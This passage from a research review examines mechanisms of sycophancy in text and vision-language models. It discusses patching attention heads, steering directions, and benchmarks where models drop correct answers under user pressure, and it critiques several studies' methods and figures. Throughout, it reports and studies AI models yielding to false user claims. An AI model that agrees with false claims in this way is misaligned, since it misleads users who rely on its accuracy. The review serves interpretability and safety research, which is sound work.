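Chen and colleagues examined what these heads encode using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from activations. When the user stated an opinion, the opinion heads strongly encoded the claimed answer but not the correct one. In the neutral run, they strongly encoded neither. The retrieval heads encoded the correct answer in the neutral run and the claimed answer in the misled run.

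The source of a restored answer can depend on which head is patched. Patching a retrieval head can carry the answer over from the donor run. An opinion head's output in the neutral run contains little about the answer, so patching it in mostly removes the user's opinion, and the later layers of the misled run must still produce the correct answer. For these text-only models, that is good evidence that the knowledge was still available. It doesn't show that the model had retrieved the correct answer and then concealed it, and the probes suggest otherwise, since they found the user's answer in the retrieval heads.

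*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* supports the idea that a model conceals what it knows when it agrees with a false claim. It patched every attention head in three models of up to 8 billion parameters, once for sycophancy and once for lying, and the heads' effects on the two tasks correlated at 0.49 to 0.93. But Chen and colleagues object that these heads may respond to truth instead of the user's opinion, so the overlap doesn't show that a model "knows" it is wrong when it agrees with a user.

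Doubt expressed without naming an answer appears to work differently. Chen and colleagues replaced the stated opinion with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and patched activations from the first turn, before the model had answered, into the second. Only four of Llama's ten strongest early heads were the same as when the user named an answer, and the correlation across early heads fell to 0.27. Several heads that mattered only under doubt encoded the model's original, correct answer. Patching them with their first-turn output helped restore that answer, so Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress it.

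When the user named a wrong answer, patching some of the same heads had the opposite effect and moved the output further towards the user's answer. These heads could be lowering the score of whichever answer was given most recently, which would be the user's answer after a stated opinion and the model's own answer when the user only expressed doubt. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation, and there is less evidence on doubt in general. Gemma changed its answer in response to doubt on only 0.8% of the questions it could answer correctly, which left 12 examples, too few to analyse.

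*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that in Gemma-3, the 32 heads from which a probe could best detect sycophancy concentrated their attention on the later part of the dialogue, while the 32 worst heads spread theirs more evenly. This is compatible with the recent conversation playing a role in sycophancy, but attention to the user's objection doesn't establish that a head causes the model to yield.

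In a VLM, a head that encodes "red" after the user expresses doubt could have copied that from the first answer in the transcript, so the encoding would not show that the photograph still had any influence.

### Is the correct answer overridden or never retrieved?

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe sycophancy as a late override of learned knowledge. They tested seven text-only models on multiple-choice questions, placing an opinion such as "I believe the right answer is B" before each question. On average, the models agreed with the wrong opinion 63.7% of the time. Claimed expertise changed the rate by at most 4.4 percentage points within any model. First-person claims produced an average of 13.6 points more agreement than claims attributed to someone else. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they included questions that the models could not answer, so some of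 the agreement replaced answers that would have been wrong anyway.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens curves for the neutral and misled runs separated around layers 16 to 19, close to where Chen and colleagues see retrieval begin. The misled run never developed a strong preference for the correct answer that the opinion could then override, and Wang and colleagues write that the opinion prevents this preference from emerging. The logit lens can miss information that is not yet in the form of an answer, so the correct answer may still have been present in the network. But the curves are evidence against the last position first settling on the truth and then changing to the user's view.

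Wang and colleagues' patching experiment confirms that the output changed, but it can't show that the false claim took hold at the patched layer. They patched Llama at layer 32, where they report that the two runs' output distributions differ most, although elsewhere they put that peak around layer 23. The patch from neutral to misled reduced sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse patch raised it to 47%. Layer 32 is the model's last layer, where a patch to the last position always reproduces the donor run's answer. The reverse result looks like an instance of this. The lowest ordinary sycophancy rate among the seven models was 46.6%, and if that model was Llama, the patch simply reproduced its usual misled behaviour.

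Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) explain more specifically how retrieval goes wrong in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*. They placed a logical, emotional or authority-based appeal for a wrong answer before the options, and replaced it with a neutral sentence in the donor prompt. They patched every attention head and feed-forward block in Llama-3, Qwen-3, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3, and measured the change in the probability of the correct option. Most components had almost no effect. In Llama-3, the largest effect came from head 24 in layer 17, the layer where Chen and colleagues found that retrieval begins in Llama-3.1.

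Sun and colleagues then separated where head 24 attends from what it copies. They restored only its attention weights and kept the value vectors, which determine the copied content, from the misled run. This raised the probability of the correct option by 42.10 percentage points, compared with 47.28 when they restored the head's whole output. Most of the head's contribution to the error therefore came from attending to the wrong option, which it copied as accurately as it would have copied the right one.

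A single direction in the residual stream at the option tokens largely determines where the head attends. Sun and colleagues call it an option-routing feature, and the option that scores highest on it tends to receive the most attention. Increasing the feature on any option made the model choose that option more often. To find where the appeal changes the feature, they replaced the appeal's key words, such as the name of the wrong answer, with anonymous substitutes. They then copied attention outputs at the option tokens from this anonymised run into the persuaded run. Copying at a few middle layers, mostly several layers before the decisive head, restored much of the correct answer's probability. The effect shrank when they held the later heads' attention fixed, which supports the proposed mechanism in which earlier heads mark an option based on the appeal and later heads copy the marked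 option.

Sun and colleagues also trained a small correction to how the decisive heads compute attention. On new factual questions, it raised accuracy under persuasion by 12.30 to 41.27 points, depending on the model, and preserved 95–96% of the answers that had been correct without persuasion. Unlike patching, this correction changes the model's weights, but it shows that the heads found by patching matter on questions outside the original sample.

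The route that Sun and colleagues describe depends on the order of the prompt. In their prompts, the user's appeal comes before the options, so it can alter the option tokens' activations. When a user objects in a second turn, the options come before the objection, so their activations are the same in the neutral and misled runs. The claim must then act at later positions, as it does through Chen and colleagues' opinion heads, which still matter in second-turn conversations. The two studies may have found different ways for a claim to affect the same retrieval step.

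These results favour misdirected retrieval over suppression of an answer already retrieved, at least when the user names a wrong answer. With a photograph, the model must also compare the options with the image and mark "red" as the match before a head can copy that option. If patching opinion heads restored "red" in a VLM, that would suggest the model had still matched "red" to the image despite the false claim. If patching did not restore it, a different circuit might be responsible, or the model might never have made the comparison reliably.

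### LLaVA and statements it should reject

In *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Thube (2025) showed LLaVA-1.5-7B photographs, each with a false statement, such as one placing a couch above a teddy bear, and had it reply TRUE or FALSE. It replied TRUE to 78% of the false statements. Thube then copied activations from a run in which the model had correctly rejected a false statement into a run on the same image in which it had accepted one. This changed the reply from TRUE to FALSE in about 23% of 420 trials.

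This is only limited evidence of restored vision. The donor is another false statement, not a neutral question. Every donor run ends in FALSE, and FALSE is the right reply in every recipient run, so a patch that carries only the instruction to say FALSE, and nothing about the image, would count as a success. Copying the same activations into runs where the model correctly says TRUE would expose this, because such a patch would make those replies wrong. A donor run that ends in FALSE about a different photograph would also be a useful test. Thube reports that the effects survive random-donor controls, but the comparison he plots is for CLIP, which scores how well an image and a text match and gives no TRUE or FALSE reply.

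It is also doubtful that LLaVA judged the statements at all. When a second statement reversed the first, for example by exchanging "left" and "right", LLaVA changed its reply in only 1.2% of cases. Giving the same reply to two opposite statements makes one reply correct whatever the image shows, so some of the FALSE replies that served as donors may have had little to do with the image. The 23% is a share of trials across different places in the network, so it is not a restoration rate in the usual sense.

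Thube locates the strongest effects in "mid-to-late cross-attention layers", but LLaVA-1.5 has no cross-attention layers. The patched components must be its ordinary attention heads, so an effect there does not by itself show that the link between text and vision is involved. The layers Thube highlights, 7 and 8, are about a quarter of the way through a 32-layer model. They could count as late only if the sweep covered just the first part of the network.

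Thube attributes the bias to instruction tuning because LLaVA and Qwen-VL-chat accept far more false statements than the matching models CLIP and SigLIP. But the two pairs also differ in architecture and in how they produce an answer, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning. Chen and colleagues' comparison of Llama before and after tuning tests this better, though it involves no images.

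### False premises in five VLMs

*Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more informative experiment. It uses questions that presuppose something the image contradicts, such as the presence of an object that isn't there, and pairs each with a question about the same image that lacks the false premise. Such a premise is a false claim by the user, although the user embeds it in a question and does not press the model to agree. This design is much closer to neutral-to-misled patching than Thube's, because the image stays fixed and the donor question does not contain the falsehood.

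For each of 256 examples, Jiang and colleagues replaced the activation of one head in the misled run with its counterpart from the clean run. They scored the change in

log p(answer implied by the premise) − log p(answer shown by the image).

They call a head a driving head if patching it lowered this difference, which means the head had been pushing the model towards the premise. They call it a resisting head if patching raised the difference, which means the head had been working against the premise. They call the method path patching, but the procedure they describe is ordinary patching of single heads, with all later layers free to respond.

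All five models, which had 7 to 8 billion parameters, contained both driving and resisting heads, mostly in the middle and later layers. The total effect of the driving heads was on average 1.51 times that of the resisting heads. The resisting effect was more concentrated, with the top five heads accounting for 27.2% of its total, compared with 14.0% for the top five driving heads.

Jiang and colleagues did not report how many answers the patches changed. They measured answers in a separate ablation test, setting the outputs of 30 to 64 driving heads to zero, depending on the model. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false premise. They selected the heads using false premises about objects, so the results for attributes, which are closer to the red-car example, also test whether ablating the same heads works for other kinds of false premise.

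| Model | Object premise, before | Object premise, after | Attribute premise, before | Attribute premise, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8 | 22.5 | 55.4 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5 | 25.9 | 55.7 | 44.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4 | 22.4 | 65.4 | 33.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0 | 42.9 | 84.9 | 59.1 |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.4 | 66.1 | 94.3 | 77.4 |

Removing the same number of random heads left the rates of following the premise near their starting values, and removing resisting heads raised them. The driving heads therefore contribute to the error, and not only on the kind of question used to find them. However, the falls in these rates do not measure how often the image-consistent answer was restored, because a model that stops accepting the premise may instead give a different wrong answer or unusable output. Jiang and colleagues also do not describe limiting the test to questions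 the model could answer without the premise. Accuracy on the paired clean questions for objects ranged from 63% to 78%, so at least a fifth of those answers were wrong.

Jiang and colleagues also tried removing the driving heads only when a probe on the resisting heads detected a conflict. Premise-following fell in all five models, for example from 44.4% to 26.2% in LLaVA-NeXT. Accuracy on clean questions changed by less than 2 points in three models but fell by 4.7 points in InternVL3 and 6.5 in LLaVA. They suggest that the probe made mistakes or that the driving heads in these two models also have other functions. If the heads do have other functions, some may be general retrieval heads that fetch whatever answer the model is about to give.

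The resisting heads are the more interesting finding for understanding what the model perceived. They could carry image information to the answer position, where the premise outweighs it. That would differ from the text-only result, in which the retrieval heads themselves switched to the claimed answer. But a head could also resist without using the image, by lowering the score of any object the user has just mentioned. Either mechanism would raise the score of the image-consistent answer relative to the claimed one. Repeating the patch with a blank image could help distinguish them. Jiang and colleagues caution that the heads' names imply nothing about what signal a head processes.

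Two related experiments on VLMs use false text that does not come from the user. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) gave models an image with a contradictory caption and asked them to report one or the other. They found heads that favour one source, and "router heads" that promote whichever source the model is told to report. A user who misdescribes a car gives no such instruction, so the router heads may have no clear source to promote. Eldagla and colleagues patched image tokens between matching and mismatching reports in chest X-ray prompts and found only a small effect, which peaked at layer 20.

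The central claim of the text-only work is that a small set of early heads registers the user's opinion before other heads retrieve the answer. Neither Thube nor Jiang and colleagues tested this. Testing it would require a label-swapped run, or some other recipient in which the answer changes without a false claim. Jiang and colleagues' driving heads could include both opinion heads and retrieval heads, so patching them might either remove the claim or supply the donor's answer.

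## Does steering away from agreement restore the answer?

Patching needs a new neutral run for every question, whereas steering uses neutral runs once to compute a direction and then makes the same change on every later prompt. This makes steering more useful as a remedy, because nobody has to know which sentence in the user's message is false. In video models, steering has greatly reduced the share of correct answers lost under pressure. It is less clear whether the steered models answer from the video or have only stopped changing their answers.

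### Building and applying an agreement direction

To build an agreement direction, the experimenter runs the same questions with and without a false claim, records the residual stream at one layer, and subtracts the averages:

v = mean of h over misled prompts − mean of h over neutral prompts.

A vector from a single pair of prompts about the red car would contain something about "blue". Averaging over many questions with different false answers largely cancels such details and leaves whatever the misled prompts have in common. That could be the user's stated opinion, but also the prompt's greater length or second turn. The averaged vector contains little about any particular car, so if subtracting it restores "red", that answer must come from the rest of the run. However, subtraction could also restore a first answer that was only a lucky guess.

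During a new run, the experimenter moves the activation a fixed distance α against this direction:

h' = h − α · v/‖v‖.

Suppose activations had only two dimensions, with a neutral mean of (1, 2) and a misled mean of (4, 6). Then v = (3, 4), its length ‖v‖ is 5, and v/‖v‖ = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that later layers produce the answer the user claimed whenever an activation's two numbers add up to more than 5. In the misled run on the red car, h is (5, 5).

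| Strength α | Misled run after steering | Sum | Answer | Neutral mean after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5, 5) | 10 | blue | (1, 2) |
| 2 | (3.8, 3.4) | 7.2 | blue | (−0.2, 0.4) |
| 5 | (2, 1) | 3 | red | (−2, −2) |

Steering with a strength of 2 does not change the answer. A strength of 5, the distance between the two means, restores "red". But it moves neutral activations just as far, to values that ordinary prompts might never produce, so steering can damage answers to questions that contain no false claim.

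As in patching, the layer matters because the claim's influence can return after an early change, and a late change may come after the model has retrieved the wrong answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chen and colleagues' results would suggest steering in layers 12 to 16.

The right steering strength depends on how large a model's activations are. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) used a strength of 2,000 for Gemma 2 27B and 200 for Qwen 3 32B, both text-only models, and steered at every token position. In a VLM where the image comes before the claim, this would also change the activations at the image tokens, which the claim cannot have affected. Steering only from the claim onwards would leave those activations unchanged.

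A fair test also needs separate sets of questions for computing the direction, choosing the layer and strength, and measuring the result. Kelkar and colleagues tuned the strength on half of their questions and tested on the other half. They repeated this with several random splits, and 12–15% of the test questions in each split were used for tuning in another.

### Steering video models on VISE

The main test on models that process images comes from Zhou, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery in Motion*. Their benchmark, VISE, has 367 videos and 6,367 multiple-choice questions. Its misleading susceptibility score is the share of initially correct answers that a model loses under pressure:

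score = (answers that change from correct to incorrect) / (initially correct answers).

Any wrong answer counts as a loss, whether or not the user suggested it. The seven kinds of pressure are:

- strong bias, where the user flatly rejects the model's answer;
- medium bias, where the user calls the answer problematic;
- suggestive bias, where the user wonders whether another answer would be more suitable;
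- "Are you sure?";
- explicit rejection, where the user doubts the correct answer by name;
- explicit endorsement, where the user tentatively proposes a wrong answer;
- mimicry, where the original prompt slips an answer into its description of the video.

Of the seven scenarios in VISE, only mimicry takes place in a single turn. In four of them the user names no answer, so a large part of the benchmark measures how readily a model changes its answer when the user doubts it. Explicit endorsement is the closest to a user saying that a red car is blue.

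Without steering, the nine models in the main comparison had average scores from 13.88 (GPT-4o mini) to 52.11 (LLaVA-OneVision-7B), where a higher score means a model lost more correct answers. Larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL lost fewer (44.92 at 7B, 18.94 at 32B and 15.26 at 72B), but newer models did not always do better. In a separate test, Gemini-2.5-Flash had the highest score of all, 64.39, compared with 37.97 for the older Gemini-1.5-Pro. On a subset of 1,158 questions about 141 longer videos, models lost 9.55% of correct answers about where something was and 22.54% of those about what would happen next.

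These rates come from videos chosen to be difficult. Zhou and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-7B to select videos on which it often abandoned correct answers and seldom corrected wrong ones. Repeating the process with InternVL 2.5 selected 87.8% of the same videos, so the difficulty is not specific to Qwen.

They computed a separate steering direction for each of three models, using 100 videos outside VISE. The table gives the scores before and after steering.

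| Pressure | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL 2.5-8B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong bias | 57.66 → 32.53 | 33.83 → 13.47 | 54.39 → 18.04 |
| Medium bias | 38.16 → 20.48 | 26.45 → 8.50 | 54.51 → 0.00 |
| Suggestive bias | 43.41 → 22.95 | 22.46 → 9.42 | 55.34 → 0.00 |
| "Are you sure?" | 45.32 → 14.11 | 16.69 → 0.38 | 59.55 → 0.00 |
| Explicit rejection | 60.54 → 18.56 | 40.45 → 1.85 | 57.05 → 0.00 |
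| Explicit endorsement | 30.55 → 18.08 | 41.44 → 3.65 | 57.10 → 0.00 |
| Mimicry | 38.79 → 9.96 | 30.41 → 6.59 | 26.82 → 4.31 |
| Average | 44.92 → 19.52 | 30.25 → 6.27 | 52.11 → 3.19 |

Zhou and colleagues report that InternVL's score falls by 38.60 points under explicit endorsement, but the fall from 41.44 to 3.65 is 37.79 points. The published figure repeats the one for explicit rejection. With the correct figure, the average reduction for explicit endorsement across the three models is 35.79 points, not 36.06. The other 20 published reductions match the scores.

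Qwen improved least, by 12.47 points, when the user proposed a wrong answer. It improved most when the user explicitly rejected its answer or asked "Are you sure?", without proposing an alternative.

Two simpler remedies did not help Qwen. Taking the majority of three sampled answers left its average at 44.71, so random sampling does not explain the losses. Telling it to check its answer against the video again raised the average to 52.84. With that instruction, the score was between 49 and 57 for every kind of pressure, which suggests that the model treated the instruction as further doubt. Prompt wording clearly matters, since Guo and colleagues' VIPER prompt did recover some lost answers.

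### Selecting key frames

Zhou and colleagues also tried changing the model's input. They used a neutral prompt to pick the three frames most relevant to the question, then had the model answer from those frames alone. This lowered Qwen's average to 30.39. It worked well against strong bias (57.66 to 17.92) but barely worked against explicit rejection (60.54 to 59.30). Accuracy on neutral questions fell by 3.74 points in Qwen and 1.13 in InternVL.

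The choice of frames matters. Qwen's average rose to 49.7 when Zhou and colleagues instead took one random frame from each third of the video. They suggest that selecting frames makes the model's attention more stable. In InternVL, selecting frames reduced the excess attention to the first frame by 41%, and attention to the frames varied less between two differently worded misleading prompts.

Having fewer frames cannot fully explain the benefit, because Qwen's score under strong bias fell from 57.66 without selection to 21.79 even with 30 selected frames. Some of the benefit may come from the selection step itself, in which the model processes the question under a neutral prompt. The method does not work for every model. In LLaVA-OneVision, selecting three, four or five frames changed no score by more than about 3 points.

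### What did the steering remove?

It is not certain that VISE's steering results come from subtracting an agreement direction. Zhou and colleagues give the formula h' = h − α · v/‖v‖ in the main text, but their appendix describes a different operation. There, they take the difference between misled and neutral activations for each pair of prompts, subtract the average difference, and find the ten directions along which the remainder varies most. They then remove part of the activation that lies in the space spanned by those directions:

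x' = x − α · π(x), with α between 0 and 1,

where π(x) is the part of x within that space. At α = 1, all of it disappears.

This procedure discards the average difference, which is the agreement direction, before looking for the ten directions. Those ten capture how the effect of pressure varies from one video to another, and may not capture its average effect. The reported strengths fit this second operation better. Zhou and colleagues tested LLaVA-OneVision at strengths of 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00. With the formula in the main text, a strength of 0.25 would move the activation by a quarter of a unit, whereas Kelkar and colleagues used strengths in the hundreds or thousands, though in other models.

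It is also odd that stronger steering worked worse. At a strength of 0.25, LLaVA-OneVision scored zero on five kinds of pressure. At 1.00, it lost 20% to 36% of its correct answers on the same five, and its score under strong bias returned almost to the baseline. If the ten directions carried the tendency to agree, removing them completely should work at least as well as removing a quarter. Zhou and colleagues suggest that strong steering distorts the model's processing. That is plausible, since the score also counts answers lost through damage, but it makes it harder to attribute the zeros at 0.25 to the removal of sycophancy. They also appear to have chosen 0.25 using the VISE scores themselves, so the zeros are probably somewhat optimistic.

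### Accurate or merely immovable?

A score of zero means only that no initially correct answer became wrong. In VISE's two-turn tests, the second prompt shows the model its own first answer, and the model can score zero by repeating that letter without using the video. All five of LLaVA-OneVision's zeros come from these tests. Its loss of 18.04% under strong bias shows that it did not always repeat itself, but doesn't explain the zeros.

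An experimenter who tests a steered model only on false claims can't tell whether it uses the image, repeats its earlier answer, or rejects whatever the user says. The test also needs neutral questions, true corrections of wrong answers, and true claims made when the model's answer is already right. The table shows how a model that followed each strategy perfectly would respond in the red car example.

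| First answer and user's reply | Uses the image | Repeats its first answer | Rejects what the user says |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Red"; user says blue | red | red | red |
| "Green"; user says red | red | green | green |
| "Red"; user says red | red | red | another colour |

Another test would put the true claim in the same prompt as the question, so the model has no earlier answer to repeat. A model that copies the user would pass both tests with true claims, so tests with false claims are still needed. Accuracy on neutral questions shows whether steering has damaged the model's general ability to answer.

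Zhou and colleagues report that neutral accuracy fell with steering, from 73.77% to 72.12% in InternVL and from 72.12% to 70.17% in Qwen. Steered InternVL and unsteered Qwen have the same number of correct answers, 4,592, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. They give no neutral accuracy for steered LLaVA-OneVision, the model with the zeros.

An appendix reports a correction receptiveness score, the share of initially wrong answers that become correct, but only for unsteered models. Despite its name, the score is a poor measure of whether a model accepts a true correction. None of the two-turn prompts proposes the right answer, and the explicit rejection prompts cast doubt on it, so a model that switches to the right answer under explicit rejection is going against the user. Selecting videos on which Qwen seldom corrected its wrong answers also lowers the score.

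The correction scores suggest that a model can resist pressure because it tends to keep its answers, right or wrong. Across the nine unsteered models, the share of correct answers lost has a correlation of about 0.7 with the correction score. GPT-4o mini lost the fewest correct answers (13.88%) but also corrected the fewest wrong ones (3.14%). The 72B version of Qwen lost a smaller share of correct answers than the 7B version, but its average correction score was also lower (10.23 versus 20.26).

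For Qwen and InternVL, the published figures are enough to show that steering helped under VISE's own kinds of pressure. If A is neutral accuracy, M the misleading susceptibility score and C the correction score, then

accuracy after pressure = A(1 − M) + (1 − A)C.

Without steering, this gives about 45% for Qwen and 55% for InternVL. Even if the steered models never corrected a wrong answer (C = 0), their accuracy would be about 56% and 68%. The same estimate can't be made for LLaVA-OneVision because its neutral accuracy is missing. The calculation also does not cover users who offer true corrections, which would not help a model that never changes its answer.

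In one text-only study, a steered model still changed some of its answers when challenged. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* steered Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on factual questions after the user had said "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" It took directions from linear probes instead of differences between means, and added them to the outputs of selected attention heads. In Gemma, the share of correct answers that became wrong fell from 40.7% to 34.4%, and accuracy after the challenge rose from 42.6% to 53.6%.

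Gemma's accuracy improved too much for the gain to come only from keeping correct answers. The percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, which would mean the unsteered model corrected 19 of 78 wrong answers (24%) and the steered model 29 of 74 (39%). In Llama, steering reduced the share of correct answers lost from 51.7% to 25.0% but barely changed the share of wrong answers corrected, from about 25% to 23%. Both steered models still changed some wrong answers to right ones, but the user never supplied the right answer, so these results do not show how the models would respond to a user who did.

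Kelkar and colleagues came closer to testing true claims. They gave steered Qwen 3 32B eight true and eight false factual statements. When steered with a direction built to represent sycophancy, the model gave the correct fact in all 16 cases, but so did the unsteered model, so the statements were too easy to show whether steering restores correct answers. An AI reviewer graded the replies, knowing which condition each came from.

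### When a low score means guessing

In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) gave five text-only models four-option questions on which a fictitious expert endorsed a wrong answer. They then estimated how much each input token contributed to the output. In four of the models, the expert's assertion made up a larger share of the expert's total influence when the model gave way than when it resisted, and the expert's credentials made up a smaller share. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that claimed expertise has little effect.

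To build the steering vector, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the five most influential tokens in each prompt with blanks and measured how the activation at the last position changed. Steering with the average change reduced agreement with the expert in all 30 combinations of model and prompt format. The largest drop was from 96.1% to 25.1%.

They interpret the low rates as a state in which deference is largely suppressed, but guessing would produce the same rates. Each question appears three times, once with each wrong option as the expert's claim. A model that ignores the expert gives the same answer every time. A wrong answer then matches one of the three claims, and a right answer matches none, so the model agrees with the expert at a rate of

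(1 − A)/3,

where A is its accuracy. An agreement rate of 25% implies an accuracy of 25%, which is what guessing among four options would give. At 60% accuracy, a model that ignored the expert would agree only 13% of the time.

At least nine of the 30 steered rates lie between 24% and 26%, and 24.3% occurs three times across two models. This looks more like damage to the models than accurate answering, although a steered model could also reach 25% by answering accurately most of the time and still following the expert on some questions. Nguyen and colleagues do not report accuracy after steering, and they take whichever of the letters A to D has the highest score, so they would record an answer even if the model was about to write nonsense. Their formula also adds the vector where it should subtract it. The vector represents the influence of the tokens behind the sycophantic answer, so adding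 it should increase agreement. If the sign is not a misprint, suppressing deference is an unlikely explanation for the drop.

They chose the combination of layer and strength that gave the lowest agreement rate on 72 prompts from the set they also used for evaluation. Selecting on agreement alone can favour settings that break the model.

### How specific are these directions?

Even if steering restores correct answers, the direction may not represent agreement. To choose layers, Zhou and colleagues projected misled and neutral activations onto the difference between their means. They then scored each layer by dividing the gap between the two average projections by their typical spread. The highest scores were 1.668 for Qwen, 0.648 for InternVL and 0.051 for LLaVA-OneVision. If the projections were normally distributed with equal spread, the best cut-off would correctly classify about 80%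 of Qwen's activations as misled or neutral, 63% of InternVL's and 51% of LLaVA-OneVision's.

The largest improvement occurred in the model whose direction was barely better than chance at distinguishing misled from neutral prompts. The direction could still capture an effect of the false claims, because differences between videos can hide a small shift that occurs consistently within each pair of prompts. But the result makes a comparison with random directions especially important, and Zhou and colleagues do not report one.

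Steering in random directions can also reduce agreement substantially. Kelkar and colleagues asked models about philosophical opinions and measured how much steering lowered the log-probability of the answer that matched the user's opinion, relative to the alternative. In Qwen, their sycophancy direction lowered it by 1.97, while ten random vectors of the same strength lowered it by an average of 1.10 (standard deviation 0.83). More than half of the effect could therefore come from disturbing the activations in almost any direction. In Gemma, the random vectors had about a quarter of the sycophancy direction's effect (0.22 compared with 0.88), which is better evidence that this direction is specific.

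Their main experiment used role vectors, which represent the difference between a model playing a character and the same model acting as its usual assistant. None of these vectors came from examples of sycophancy. Steering towards a skeptic, a devil's advocate or a judge had, on average, 68% of the targeted direction's effect in Gemma and 98% in Qwen.

The role vectors were nearly orthogonal to the targeted direction, with cosine similarities below 0.17 in absolute value. Moving an activation 200 units along such a vector changes its position along the targeted direction by less than 34 units. Different changes to the activations can thus reduce agreement by similar amounts, although they may still act through the same mechanism in later layers. Successfully steering along a direction therefore does not show that the model uses that direction to represent agreement.

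A role's name also does not reliably predict how steering towards it affects agreement. Steering towards a "scientist" or a "contrarian" reduced agreement in Gemma, but in Qwen, reducing agreement required steering away from them. A change in log-probability may also change few answers. In Qwen, the judge vector achieved 86% of the targeted direction's effect on log-probability, but reduced the share of sycophantic answers by only 4.4 percentage points, compared with 20.9 for the targeted direction. The questions concerned philosophical opinions, so none of these changes restored a factually correct answer.

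Steering a few components may be more precise than changing the whole residual stream. The table compares the interventions in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* by the percentage of initially correct answers that became wrong after the user expressed doubt.

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Prompt to stay truthful | 40.7 | 37.5 |
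| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Random direction, feed-forward blocks | 42.6 | 44.7 |
| Probe direction, attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Probe direction, feed-forward blocks | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |

Only steering the attention heads clearly did better than steering along the random directions, even though probes on Gemma's residual stream had detected sycophancy with up to 99.6% accuracy. A direction can therefore be used to detect sycophantic runs almost perfectly even when steering along it has little effect on the answer.

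Steering the attention heads had a smaller advantage on other sets of questions. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, it reduced the share of lost answers from 52.0% to 44.4% in Gemma and from 63.9% to 58.8% in Llama. The prompt to stay truthful did about as well in Llama (58.3%). On ARC, a set of science questions, Gemma barely improved (52.4% to 51.5%).

The head directions seem to represent something other than general truthfulness. Steering Gemma along an existing "truthful" direction improved the accuracy of both its first and second answers, but did not reduce the share of correct answers it abandoned. The average cosine similarity between the head directions and the "truthful" directions was −0.22.

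A difference between two means can also combine several features. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, tried to separate them in Llama-3.1-8B. They had a model rewrite each reply at seven levels, from strongly disagreeing to strongly sycophantic. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into many features with only a few of them active at once, and kept the features that increased steadily with the level of sycophancy.

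On 50 prompts in which users described themselves and asked for an opinion, setting the selected features to zero gave a sycophancy score of 0.33, where lower is better. Steering with features from a simple two-way contrast gave 0.45 to 0.47. Filtering the features appears to help, but 0.33 was the best of ten variants on a small sample. A system prompt against sycophancy gave the same score.

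## Does steering toward what the image shows restore the answer?

Subtracting an agreement direction weakens what the user's claim adds to the activations. Researchers can instead try to strengthen the opposing evidence by adding a visual-truth direction, a steering vector meant to represent what the image shows. They have built most of these vectors from pictures that defy expectation, such as a blue strawberry, where the rival answer "red" comes from the model's own knowledge and not from a user's false claim. The vectors move answers towards the image, but the share that moves ranges from about one in seven to more than nine in ten, depending largely on which two sets of runs the researchers compared.

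### Two questions about one blue strawberry

Much of this work uses Visual CounterFact, a dataset that Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Pixels Versus Priors*. They chose objects with a strongly expected colour, found photographs of them on white backgrounds, and changed each object's hue while keeping its texture and shading. They picked each new colour from the five common colours that LLaVA-NeXT ranked least likely for the object. The dataset has 575 pairs of normal and recoloured pictures, plus 877 pairs that reverse the relative size of two objects, for example by showing a fly larger than a strawberry.

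In three models of about 7 billion parameters, knowledge of an object's usual colour rarely overrode the recoloured pictures. When asked what colour "this" strawberry is, the models gave the colour shown 82–84% of the time for recoloured pictures and 82–87% for normal ones, and most errors were between similar colours such as gold and orange. When asked what colour "most" strawberries are while shown a blue one, they gave the usual colour only 38–47% of the time. Lietzow and colleagues found the same imbalance in five models. On colour, these models more often rely too much on the picture than too little, so a vector that steers them towards the picture can correct few of their errors.

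Golovanevsky and colleagues built their vector from the two questions. Both runs contain the same recoloured picture, and the vector is

s = mean of h after "this" − mean of h after "most",

where h comes from the feed-forward block at the last position. They added s at that position over several consecutive layers to move answers towards the picture, and used −s to move them towards stored knowledge. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed as intended.

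| Model | Colour, towards picture | Colour, towards knowledge | Size, towards picture | Size, towards knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 89.9 | 57.2 | 66.9 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 93.6 | 56.8 | 85.5 | 52.4 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 94.0 | 46.3 | 71.4 | 45.2 |

For steering towards the picture, the averages are 92.5% for colour and 74.6% for size. The conference abstract of *Pixels Versus Priors* gives higher figures, 99.3% and 80.8%.

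These may not be restoration rates. The vector contains the difference between two questions, so adding it to a run about "most" strawberries should work much like changing "most" to "this". The answer "blue" would then match the picture but be wrong for the question. Golovanevsky and colleagues write that they steered only inputs the model had answered incorrectly. But wrong answers about "this" strawberry mostly came from confusing hues, so it is unclear which errors the changes towards the picture corrected. They also appear to have computed the vectors from the same pictures they tested them on. The experiment does show that the choice between picture and knowledge can still be changed at the last position fairly late in the network, around layers 16 to 21 for colour.

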